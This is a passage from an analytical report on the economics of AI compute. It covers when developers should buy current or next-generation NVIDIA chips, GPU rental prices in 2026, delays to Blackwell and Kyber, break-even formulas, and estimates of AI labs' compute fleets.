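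A longer gap lowers the estimated cost of the run because the chips have already lost value by the time training starts, and the method counts only the value they lose during training. If the chips were busy during the gap, other projects used up the earlier value. If they were idle, the company still lost that money, but the estimate leaves it out. The test is therefore good evidence that the gap barely affects estimates of training cost, but it doesn't measure the cost of leaving a cluster idle.

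### Old chips in the market of 2026

The study covers models published up to the end of 2023. In 2026, rents for old chips rose. On NVIDIA's November earnings call, Kress said that customers were renewing Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate and that rents for the Blackwell Ultra B300 had risen more than 60% since its introduction, according to Observer.

Cloud companies reported price increases too. CoreWeave's rents for Hopper chips and the older Ampere generation rose 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). Nebius, another company that rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand prices on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives increases of 17% for the H100, to $4.50 an hour, and 21% for the B300, to $9.50 an hour.

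Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took the figures from the price tracker Ornn. Every GPU model in the data rented for 9% to 143% more than straight-line depreciation over six years would imply.

Most of these figures come from companies that sell or invest in AI computing, and "up to twice" is the top of a range. Advertised rents can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But the sources agree that rents rose, even for chips one or two generations old.

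At these rents, the company with the empty building has good reason to buy now and replace later. Nebius charges $8.50 an hour for a B200, more than twice the $3.75 needed to cover even a 44% loss in value. The company could charge much less than that and still come out ahead.

Rising rents help less if the company can fill the building only once. Renting out a B200 for an hour earned about 45% as much in January as in October, so p was about 0.45 over that period for a company that sells computing. This shortens the break-even horizon for a six-month wait at r = 2.5 from 10 months to about 8, because a company that left its building empty early in the year missed the months when computing was cheapest.

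High rents for old chips depend on new ones being scarce. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin GPU costs its operator $3.57 an hour and does 3.5 times as much FP8 arithmetic as a GB200. If anyone could rent Rubin at cost, an hour on a GB200 would be worth only about $1.02 for FP8 training, less than the $1.84 it costs to own and run one. The old chips could be worth even less for serving users. CoreWeave (2026) reports that its first Rubin racks produced 4.8 times as many tokens as GB200 racks for one customer, the AI company Cognition. At that ratio, the GB200 hour would be worth about $0.74.

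Rents may have begun to fall in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which summarises a report by The Information, quotes an unnamed executive who saw rents on multi-year leases for some of NVIDIA's most advanced chips fall 30% to 40% within weeks. The head of Featherless AI said he had signed three- to five-year leases on two kinds of Blackwell chip for up to 20% less than the October average. On-demand rents for the B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

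SpaceX, which rents out AI clusters, cut its short-term price for small groups of Blackwell GPUs from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to IT之家's *降幅约 20%~35%* (2026), a summary of a SemiAnalysis report. It also offered capacity for delivery in early 2027 at about $5 an hour. Longer contracts are usually cheaper, so the gap between $5 and $10 doesn't necessarily mean SpaceX expects rents to halve. If they did halve, p would be about 2, and the horizon at r = 2.5 would be 14 months.

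It is too early to call this a lasting decline. In the week to 28 November, B200 rents rose 4.7% while B300 rents fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Even a 40% fall from October would leave B200 rents about a third higher than in January. The investor Tomasz Tunguz told Observer that nobody knew how long the pricing power would last. A company can value the next six months of computing at a discount to late-2026 rents, but a plan that needs those rents to hold for four years is much riskier.

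### Renting instead of buying

A company that rents chips doesn't lose money when the chips lose value. It can use today's chips until the next generation arrives and then switch, so it doesn't have to choose between starting now and getting better chips. In return, it pays the owner a margin. When Cottier and colleagues priced the same training runs at cloud rental rates, the costs were on average about twice those of a developer that owned its hardware.

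If renting cost twice as much as owning a chip that depreciates smoothly, six months of rent would be about 30% of the purchase price. That is less than the 44% a buyer could lose by purchasing just before a release, so renting used to be a sensible way to bridge a short wait. It is much less attractive at late-2026 prices, because six months of a B200 at Nebius's on-demand rate costs about $37,000, roughly the price of the GPU. A company that has a powered building and can buy chips would pay far less by owning them, even for a short time.

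Rental contracts determine who loses money when better chips arrive. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google let the customers leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period, according to NOWnews. After that period, a customer pays for at most three months of chips it no longer wants, and SpaceX has to find another customer for them. SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic might not renew a contract for about 50,000 H200s. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts, according to IT之家.

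Other customers have to commit early even when they rent. CoreWeave expected to receive about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. A developer that prepays for a fixed number of chips has less freedom to switch to the next generation, much as if it had bought them.

Owning chips isn't always profitable either, even when rents are high. CoreWeave earned $207 million in operating income in the third quarter and paid $846 million in interest. It raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Most computing is sold under long private contracts, so higher prices raise an owner's revenue slowly. The investor Jim Chanos, who profits if CoreWeave's share price falls, put the company's pre-tax return on invested capital at 2% to 3%.

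CoreWeave's interest comes to roughly 7% a year on its $46.9 billion of debt. At that rate, borrowing the money to buy a chip costs about 3.6% of the chip's price over six months, much less than the chip could lose in value. Interest is therefore a minor reason to postpone a purchase if the buyer can borrow the money.

NVIDIA has helped some customers get that money. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space for NVIDIA hardware. In November, Kress said NVIDIA was "rigorously evaluating" future commitments and guarantees, according to Observer. A company that depends on this support also risks not getting it if it waits a year.

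### Spreading purchases across generations

The case against buying everything at once is clearest for very large sums. In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant considered a company with $150 billion to spend on a cluster, a figure he extrapolated from OpenAI's finances. OpenAI had raised enough for a $30 billion site when it expected revenue of $12 billion a year. If revenue kept tripling each year, it would be about five times as high 18 months later, when Rubin was due, and might support a site five times as expensive.

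The money would buy about 30,000 Rubin racks. The participant estimated that, if NVIDIA delivered them all in early 2027, the company could finish a training run of 5e28 FLOP in BF16 by the middle of the year. That estimate looks too high, because at the speed NVIDIA has since published, 30,000 racks at 40% utilisation would do about 2.7e28 FLOP in three months and 3.6e28 in four.

He thought delivery of so many racks to one customer would more likely slip towards 2028, when Rubin Ultra was expected. In that case, the company should spend less than the full $150 billion on Rubin in 2027, accept a training run of about 2e28 FLOP, and save the rest for Rubin Ultra.

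This is consistent with the earlier result that a company with one budget and one target date should never split its spending, because that result assumes the company can get all of today's chips immediately. If part of an order wouldn't arrive until a few months before Rubin Ultra, w is only those few months for that part of the money. With a four-month wait and r = 2, waiting is better for any target more than eight months away. For racks that NVIDIA can deliver a year before Rubin Ultra, the target must be more than 24 months away, so the case for holding back is much weaker.

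Rubin Ultra's reported delay and smaller size show the main risk of this plan. A company that saved money for Rubin Ultra may have to wait longer for a smaller gain, with fewer Rubin racks in the meantime. The same participant also pointed out that extra money can't speed up chip production much within a few months, so a company that plans to expand gradually can't easily get more compute if it suddenly needs it.

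Another participant doubted that investors would provide such sums, and thought they wouldn't put up $100 billion if the next training run disappointed. Buying in stages limits the loss in that case. It also means the models trained on each cluster have to be good enough to raise money for the next one, which is a reason not to leave the first building empty.

Cloud companies have another reason to spread their purchases. Nadella's worry about depreciating a single generation for years makes sense if a release can take 44% off the value of every chip a company owns. A company with chips of several ages has smaller losses more often. This doesn't reduce the average loss, but a company that has borrowed heavily to buy its chips might not survive a large loss.

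### Falling behind rivals

If a rival fills a similar building with today's chips, it finishes a three-month run of 3 units in month 3. The company that waits six months finishes its own three-month run in month 9, with 7.5 units. For half a year, the rival has a newer model to sell. After that, the company has the larger run, but only until the rival gets the new chips too. A rival that can afford a second building could install the new chips there on the same day as the company, and then waiting would give the company no lead.

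The effect of a six-month delay depends on how fast the market is growing. If a company's revenue triples each year and the delay sets all of that growth back by six months, its revenue at any later date is 42% lower. If investors provide money in proportion to revenue, its next cluster is also 42% smaller. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes that all of the company's revenue growth depends on one building. A developer with ten similar clusters would lose far less by leaving one site empty.

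Token prices can also fall during the delay. Observer reports that Kress said they had dropped nearly 60% since May. A chip that started work in November would have needed to produce about 2.5 times as many tokens per hour as one in May to earn the same amount. The decline probably reflects a changing mix of models as well as cheaper computing, so it may overstate the loss on any one product.

There is little direct evidence of what a late model costs its developer, but the largest companies pay a great deal to have compute early. According to IT之家, Anthropic was due to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, or almost $19 billion over six months. The chips it rents include H200s, from a generation that Blackwell and then Rubin have replaced. The size of the payments suggests that Anthropic would lose a lot by going without this compute until it could get newer chips. However,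 the payments cover computing for any purpose, so they don't isolate the value of staying ahead of competitors.

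## From a chip's launch to a working cluster

The wait in the break-even rule ends when the company's new cluster starts working. Roadmaps and launch events give earlier dates, so a company that plans around them may leave its building empty many months longer than it intended.

### Four dates for one generation

A chipmaker announces a product, ships the first production systems to paying customers, and later ships in volume. The date that matters for training is when a large enough cluster is running.

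| | Blackwell racks | Rubin racks |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First shipments | Late 2024 | August 2026 |
| Volume shipments | 2025 | August to October 2026 |
| Working clusters | 2025 | First racks running by November 2026 |
| Gigawatt-scale sites | 2026 | 2027 at the earliest |

NVIDIA published details of Rubin's design on 5 January 2026 and says volume shipments began in its third quarter, which ended on 25 October. Observer reports that Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November. The first racks were therefore running in data centers about ten months after the launch event.

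The phrase "full production" is a poor guide to any of these dates, because factories have to make the chips well before anyone can assemble and test a rack. NVIDIA announced in March that the Rubin platform's chips were in full production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026). At the end of May, NVIDIA said the platform was "ramping into full production" and that production shipments would start in the fall. The first revenue shipments came in August, slightly ahead of that schedule but five months after the March announcement.

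The 2026 date for gigawatt-scale Blackwell sites comes from a late-2025 forum estimate. It implies a volume lag, the time between a generation's first shipments and the date when most of its clusters are working, of roughly one and a half to two years. According to the estimate, this is normal for a new generation. Factories need many months to produce each part of a data center, and up to two years for closely related systems such as the GB200 and GB300. A more complicated rack would delay the whole schedule, but the first fifth of the systems would still be ready long before the rest.

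According to the forum estimate, a developer could use that first fifth for reinforcement learning, because even a small part of a new generation can match most of the old one in computing power. Serving a very large model to hundreds of millions of users has to wait for the rest. A company with few users can start serving such a model sooner, so the same delay in volume holds back some developers more than others.

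### Rubin's first months

*Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. NVIDIA's data center revenue that quarter was $107.6 billion, so more than 80% came from other products. NVIDIA calls Rubin's ramp the fastest in its history, as it did Blackwell's, which brought in about $11 billion in its first quarter. But a Rubin GPU costs almost twice as much to own and run as a GB200 (Blackwell) GPU, so NVIDIA may have shipped about the same number of GPUs both times.

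*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that large cloud companies brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. The one-month figure comes from NVIDIA and describes how quickly experienced operators got Rubin systems working. It doesn't include the time a customer waits for enough racks to fill a site. For a buyer with r = 2.5, saving a month shortens the break-even horizon by 1.7 months.

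By 1 December, NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Based on the forum estimate of about 4,000 racks per gigawatt, a gigawatt-scale site would use four months of worldwide shipments at that pace. NVIDIA's figure of 400,000 GPUs per gigawatt implies about 5,600 racks, or five and a half months of shipments.

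No customer gets every rack, and one that received a quarter of the shipments would need 16 months to fill a gigawatt, even by the lower count. A company with a 100-megawatt building would need only about 400 racks, which it could get in four months with a tenth of the shipments.

Rubin shipments should speed up. Fubon Research projects that NVIDIA will supply 8.2 million data center GPUs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. That averages about 680,000 a month, so Rubin racks accounted for only about a tenth of the total in late 2026. If they made up half, NVIDIA would ship about 4,700 racks a month, enough for more than a gigawatt. The four-month figure therefore reflects an early stage of Rubin shipments, and supply alone wouldn't rule out a gigawatt-scale Rubin site in 2027.

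Gradual delivery lengthens the effective wait. If the first racks arrive after w months and the rest follow evenly over m months, the average rack arrives after w + m/2 months. When today's chips are available immediately and the target date falls after the last delivery, the rule becomes:

**break-even horizon = (w + m/2) × r ÷ (r − 1)**

With a six-month wait and r = 2.5, delivering the new chips over four months raises the horizon from 10 months to about 13, and delivering them over eight months raises it to about 17. If today's chips also took four months to arrive, the horizon would be 12 months. A buyer comparing two generations should therefore ask for the full delivery schedule of each. A training run that needs the whole cluster can't start until the last rack is working.

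### Factories and memory

NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Kress as saying in November that demand was "far exceeding supply". NVIDIA is paying suppliers to expand, but new factory capacity takes about as long to arrive as a new chip generation.

One shortage is in substrates, the layers that connect a chip package to the circuit board below. Kinsus, a Taiwanese supplier, plans to increase the substrate capacity it reserves for NVIDIA to more than 3.5 times its current level. NVIDIA expects production under that agreement to begin in the second half of 2027 and the added capacity to be in place in the third quarter of 2028, the year its roadmap gives for the Feynman generation. Much of the capacity NVIDIA is paying for now will therefore go to generations after Rubin, and Rubin's supply in 2027 will depend mostly on existing factories.

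Testing and packaging capacity is also tight. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA plans to double its chip-testing capacity by 2027, and its partner Amkor aims to increase one kind of packaging capacity by 300% by the end of 2028. These expansions have to keep pace with one another because a rack needs every part. The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reports that a Rubin rack has 1.3 million components.

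Each Rubin GPU needs eight stacks of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, which comes to 576 stacks per rack and about 2.3 million per gigawatt. SK Hynix has led this market, and Samsung's entry as a large supplier of HBM4 should ease the constraint on supply, as 박 reports. But NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, and Shilov attributes most of the latest increase to memory, which suggests that NVIDIA considers memory scarce enough to pay for in advance.

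Assembly has become much faster. NVIDIA says a worker can put together one of Rubin's compute trays in five minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the previous design, because a circuit board replaces the cables inside. With 18 trays per rack, this would save more than 30 hours of work per rack, or over 120,000 hours for the 4,000 racks in a one-gigawatt cluster. Faster assembly removes one possible bottleneck, but it doesn't help a factory that is short of memory or substrates.

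### Rack power and buildings

Each generation packs more power into a rack. NVIDIA announced 600 kilowatts for Rubin Ultra's Kyber rack, far above the forum estimate's figures for the GB200 and Rubin. With another 10% for network equipment, a 100-megawatt building could hold these numbers:

| Rack | Power per rack | Racks in 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 140 kW | 650 |
| Rubin | 225 kW | 400 |
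| Kyber, as first announced | 600 kW | 150 |

The Kyber figure may now be too high, because it dates from when Rubin Ultra was planned with four computing dies per GPU. With two dies per GPU, a Kyber rack would hold as many dies as two Rubin racks, which together draw 450 kilowatts.

Suppose the company designed its building for 650 GB200 racks. The building would have enough total power for 400 Rubin racks, but each position would have wiring and cooling for only 140 kilowatts. A Rubin rack needs 60% more than that, and even at its lower power setting it needs about 190 kilowatts. The company would have to bring more power and coolant to 400 of the positions and leave the rest, almost 40%, empty.

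A 140-kilowatt position isn't suitable for a 225-kilowatt rack, even though Rubin uses the same basic rack as Blackwell, which NVIDIA calls Oberon. NVIDIA also says its current racks share the same "power, cooling, and mechanical envelopes", which makes it easier to combine Rubin's compute, storage and network racks in one room but doesn't solve this problem. The power mismatch was part of Nadella's objection to building too much for a single generation.

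Whether the building suits the chips matters most to a company that wants to install today's chips and replace them later. It has to size the wiring and cooling for the second generation from the start, and pay for capacity that the first won't use. If it builds only for Blackwell, the swap may take months of construction, during which the cluster can't run.

Chips that use more power need more cooling, because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. The server maker Supermicro began shipping Rubin racks in September and sells them with liquid cooling and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*. Buying them together from one supplier reduces the risk that a missing pump or power unit will delay a finished rack.

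NVIDIA and Foxconn plan to deliver containers with seven Rubin racks and their cooling already installed. NVIDIA says this could cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days. Filling 100 megawatts would take about 58 containers. But the 14 days start only when the site is ready, so they don't include the time needed to get permits and a power connection, which delay many projects.

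### The Blackwell delays

Blackwell had problems with both the chip and the rack. In August 2024, The Information reported that a design flaw would delay the chip by three months or more. Later that month, NVIDIA said it had changed the chip's mask, the pattern used to print its circuits, so that more of the chips would work.

In January 2025, The Information reported that the first Blackwell racks were overheating and had faulty connections between chips, and that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders. Some customers decided to wait for a later version of the rack, while others planned to buy Hopper chips. Microsoft had intended to install at least 50,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI asked for Hopper chips there instead.

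These reports relied on unnamed sources, but buying Hopper chips would have made sense. Blackwell offered only about 1.5 times as much computing per gigawatt in FP8 or BF16. At that ratio, the total computing done on Blackwell catches up with Hopper's after three times the length of the wait. A customer that expected working Blackwell racks six months later than Hopper chips would therefore get more computing from Hopper by any target date less than 18 months away. Blackwell's much larger memory was still a reason to wait, particularly for a company that wanted to serve bigger models.

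Rubin has gone more smoothly so far. One plausible reason is that engineers had already solved most of the problems with the Oberon rack. The GB200 combined a new chip with a new kind of rack, whereas Rubin put a new chip into a rack that factories and cloud companies had used for more than a year.

### The Kyber dispute

Kyber is a new rack that would join 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs into one scale-up system, twice as many as Oberon. On 5 July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than 12 months, into 2028.

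The difficulty is a circuit board that replaces more than 20,000 cables and carries every link between the GPUs. James cites trade analyses that describe it as almost a square meter in area, with 78 layers. In November, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* put the number of layers at 156. High-end server boards have 15 to 20 layers, so a board with either number would be very hard to make.

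The planned substitutes have problems too. NVIDIA considered bolting two Oberon racks together, but large customers objected to the "odd design and heavy operational burden" (SemiAnalysis, quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*). Another design, linking eight racks optically, will probably also be late or ship only in small numbers.

NVIDIA replied on 6 July, "Our roadmap is intact." It didn't answer follow-up questions, so it was unclear whether it meant the original roadmap or a revised one. Tu's sources in Taiwan's supply chain thought the problem was unlikely to change NVIDIA's chip plans. A few days later, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* (Li, 2026) contrasted NVIDIA's denial with the reported difficulty of manufacturing the board.

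In November, NVIDIA again said that its roadmap was "on track", and Kerravala gives the schedule as Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. NVIDIA and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because at its March conference NVIDIA presented Rubin Ultra in 72-GPU racks as well as in Kyber. If the chip ships in the existing rack in 2027 and Kyber follows in 2028, NVIDIA will have kept to its chip schedule and SemiAnalysis will have been right about the rack. A buyer with a 2027 target should plan on 72-GPU racks.

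For such a buyer, the chip may not be worth waiting for either. NVIDIA advertised 100 petaFLOPS in FP4 for the four-die Rubin Ultra. A two-die version with half that speed would reach 50 petaFLOPS, the same as the headline figure for today's Rubin. Unless NVIDIA makes the two-die version faster in some other way, r per GPU would be about 1 in FP4, and waiting for extra arithmetic speed would never be worthwhile. The remaining gains would come from memory and from the larger scale-up system, which depends on Kyber.

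Kyber's delay could also affect later generations, because NVIDIA describes the rack as the foundation for Feynman. In the late-2025 forum estimate, large scale-up systems for Rubin Ultra launch in 2027 and reach gigawatt scale in late 2028 or 2029. If they launch a year later and still take as long to reach gigawatt scale, they will reach it in late 2029 or 2030.

### Adding slippage to the break-even rule

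A buyer can include the risk of delay by using the expected wait instead of the scheduled one. Let q be the probability that the new chips are late and s the number of extra months if they are:

**break-even horizon = (w + q × s) × r ÷ (r − 1)**

Suppose the new chips are due in 6 months, r is 2.5, and there is a 30% chance of a further 6-month delay. The possible delay raises the expected wait from 6 months to 7.8 and the horizon from 10 months to 13.

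The formula holds if the target date is later than the delayed arrival. For a nearer target, late chips contribute nothing, and the table allows for this. It gives the horizon in months for a scheduled wait of six months and r = 2.5:

| Length of the possible delay | 10% chance | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 months | 10.8 | 13 | 15 |
| 12 months | 10.8 | 14 | 20 |

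At the 13-month horizon, the two options yield the same compute on average. Starting now yields 13 units for certain, while waiting yields 17.5 if the chips arrive on time but only 2.5 if they are late. A company that couldn't survive getting only 2.5 units should start now even if its target is somewhat more than 13 months away. Once the target is more than 20 months away, waiting yields more even if the chips are six months late.

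The company can reduce this risk by keeping the option to buy current chips later. If it learns in month 6 that the new generation is late, it can fill the building with current chips at once and get 7 units by month 13, instead of 2.5. With this fallback, the horizon drops from 13 months to 11.7. OpenAI's reported request for Hopper chips was one example. Such a fallback works only if the older chips are available at short notice and suit the building, and in late 2026 a buyer couldn't count on finding a large number of them.

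The 30% in the example is illustrative, and three cases are too few to estimate a real probability. In those three, Blackwell reportedly slipped by at least a few months and Kyber by more than a year, while Rubin arrived on schedule. Both late products needed a new rack and Rubin didn't, so a buyer has reason to assume a higher risk of delay when a new generation also changes the rack.

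## How several clusters add up by a given date

A large AI developer opens new sites every few months and keeps the old ones running, so its compute at any date comes from several generations of chips. The total by a date T is the sum of what each running cluster has done since it started:

**compute by T = sum over running clusters of (speed × utilisation × months since start)**

### Three one-gigawatt clusters

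Suppose a developer plans three one-gigawatt clusters. Under Plan A, it fills all three with Blackwell chips and starts them in January 2026, July 2026 and January 2027. Under Plan B, cluster 1 is the same, but clusters 2 and 3 each start six months later than in Plan A and use Rubin chips, which do 2.5 times as much FP8 computing per gigawatt.

The table gives compute in Blackwell-gigawatt-months. One unit is the work a one-gigawatt Blackwell cluster does in a month, or about 2.1e27 FLOP in FP8 at 40% utilisation. Each sum lists the compute from clusters 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

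| By the start of | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 12 + 6 + 0 = 18 | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 |
| July 2027 | 18 + 12 + 6 = 36 | 18 + 15 + 0 = 33 |
| January 2028 | 24 + 18 + 12 = 54 | 24 + 30 + 15 = 69 |

From July 2027, Plan B does 6 units a month and Plan A does 3, so Plan B closes the remaining 3-unit gap in a month and overtakes Plan A in August 2027.

If the developer trains in BF16, r is only 1.15. Plan B still trails in January 2028, with a total of about 45 against 54, and would not catch up until August 2030. To be ahead by January 2028, Plan B needs an r above 1.67, because its two Rubin clusters will have run for a combined 18 months by then, compared with 30 for the Blackwell clusters they replace.

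Each delayed cluster also has its own break-even date. At r = 2.5, it falls 10 months after the cluster's original start, which is May 2027 for cluster 2 and November 2027 for cluster 3. A developer with a target date between those two should delay only cluster 2. By September 2027, doing so yields 48 units, compared with 45 for Plan B and 42 for Plan A. A forecaster needs the combined total, but the developer gets more compute by deciding separately for each cluster.

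Plan B's dates are optimistic, given how few Rubin racks NVIDIA was shipping each month in late 2026. If both Rubin clusters start three months later than planned, the two plans are tied at 54 units in January 2028. If they start six months late, Plan A has 54 units on that date and Plan B has 39, and Plan B doesn't overtake Plan A until June 2028.

### The same plans with equal budgets

The example gives both plans the same power, which favors Plan B because a gigawatt of Rubin chips costs more. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a GB200 rack costs about $3 million and that a gigawatt can power about 5,100 of them, so the racks for one Blackwell cluster cost about $15 billion. If purchase prices differ by as much as the hourly costs given earlier, a gigawatt of Rubin racks costs about 40% more, or $21 billion. The racks would then cost about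 $46 billion for Plan A and $58 billion for Plan B.

With only $46 billion to spend, the developer could fill about 70% of each Rubin building, so each Rubin cluster would do 1.8 units a month instead of 2.5. Plan A would lead by 36 units to 29 in July 2027. Plan B would overtake it in mid-November and lead by 56 to 54 in January 2028, but prices are too uncertain for a 4% lead to be significant. In BF16, Rubin does less computing per dollar than the GB200, so Plan B would never catch up.

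A forecast that assumes smooth progress would miss Plan B's advantage. Epoch AI estimates that chips' cost-effectiveness improves by about 30% a year on average over the long run. At that rate, chips bought six months later are only 1.14 times as cost-effective, and Plan B trails in January 2028, with about 45 against 54.

### Three totals that forecasts mix up

A forecast of a company's compute can refer to its total to date, the compute of its largest training run, or the speed of all its chips on a given day. The two plans, with equal power and r = 2.5, show how different the answers can be:

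| Measure in July 2027 | Plan A | Plan B | Plan B leads from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, once cluster 3 has started | 3 units a month | 6 units a month | January 2027 |
| Largest three-month run in one cluster | 3 units | 7.5 units | February 2027 |
| Total since January 2026 | 36 units | 33 units | August 2027 |

Plan B has more computing speed as soon as its first Rubin cluster starts. Five weeks later, that cluster has done more computation than a Blackwell cluster does in three months, so Plan B also has the larger training run. Its total compute stays behind for another six months because it has to make up for the time when the buildings stood empty.

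The three totals also have different uses. The largest run is relevant to how capable the next model might be. Computing speed on a given date determines how many users and experiments a company can support, and total compute to date is a better indicator of how much research it has been able to do.

### What companies had by the end of 2025

Public estimates mostly describe computing speed on a given day. OpenAI disclosed that it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, and estimated 1.9 for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts these figures into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same combined FP8 speed.

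Epoch assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as NVIDIA's sales about one quarter earlier, to allow time for installation. It then divides the power capacity by the power each kind of chip needs, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts and a GB200 GPU about 2,090, and each GB200 GPU counts as 2.53 H100s. The resulting estimate is about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 384,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025.

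A separate estimate based on OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the estimate based on power. For the end of 2024, it gives 506,000, about a third more than the power-based estimate.

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
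| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

SpaceXAI's estimate is the most reliable because most of its chips are at two sites that its parent company has described in detail. Anthropic's figure for 2025 comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch had to guess what share of each company's hardware its AI lab used, and put both at around half. The intervals for the top four overlap, so their order in the table is uncertain.

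Newer chips raised OpenAI's computing power per megawatt. At the end of 2024, it had about 640 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The capacity it added in 2025 had about 1,040 per megawatt, or 1.6 times as many. By the end of 2025, it had roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips, but the Blackwell chips supplied more than 60% of their combined speed.

Installation delays can greatly affect these estimates. According to Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. If installation took one quarter, about 16 million of them were running, and if it took two quarters, about 12 million were. Counting every chip sold as running would therefore overstate the world's computing speed by 25% to 67%.

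If OpenAI's capacity grew at a steady percentage rate between these year-end figures, it averaged about 210,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 900,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, it would have performed about 2.8e28 FLOP in FP8 over the two years. The true total is probably lower, because chips that serve users or run small experiments usually achieve less than 40%.

About four-fifths of that compute came in 2025. At its end-of-2025 speed, OpenAI could have repeated two years of computation in less than eight months. When a fleet grows this fast, its total compute depends mostly on the newest clusters, so a delay to an old cluster soon has little effect on the total.

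### Why the largest run is much smaller

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. At 40% utilisation, the run would have taken between 1.2e26 and 5.6e26 FLOP in BF16. All of OpenAI's chips could have done about 2.6e27 FLOP that year, so its largest run used roughly 5% to 20% of the total.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving users. Only about $0.5 billion of this total, or 7%, paid for the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research.

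Smaller companies follow a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending for OpenAI, 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for its competitor MiniMax. Final runs probably account for a higher share of computing operations than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

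A company's largest training run can shrink while its fleet grows. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training compute fell between the two models while OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion. OpenAI had found that it could improve a smaller model more cheaply with reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. According to Epoch, doing this at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too much time and too many experiments while competitors were releasing models.

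Older chips add to a company's total compute but seldom to its largest training run. A developer has good reason to put that run on its newest large cluster, which is faster and has better links between chips. It usually rents its chips for several years, so it keeps using the older ones for serving and experiments or lets another company have them.

In September 2024, SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 set a record for computing capacity at a single site, with 100,000 Hopper chips, according to Epoch AI. In May 2026, SpaceXAI agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic but kept most of the newer Colossus 2.

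A company's chips are also spread over many sites, so a training run confined to one site can use only some of them. Anthropic's largest site at the end of 2025, an Amazon campus in Indiana, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or 40% of the company's estimated fleet. A run may not use all of a large cluster, either. Meta built a cluster with 100,000 H100s, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

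### One run across several sites

If the developer in the example could link its three clusters, its largest three-month run starting in July 2027 would have 9 units under Plan A and 18 under Plan B, compared with 3 and 7.5 in one cluster.

The simplest way to link sites is data parallelism. Each site holds a copy of the model and uses its share of a batch of training text to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites combine their results, update their copies and start the next batch. They have to exchange about as much data as the model contains after every batch, so the method works only if the exchange takes much less time than the computing.

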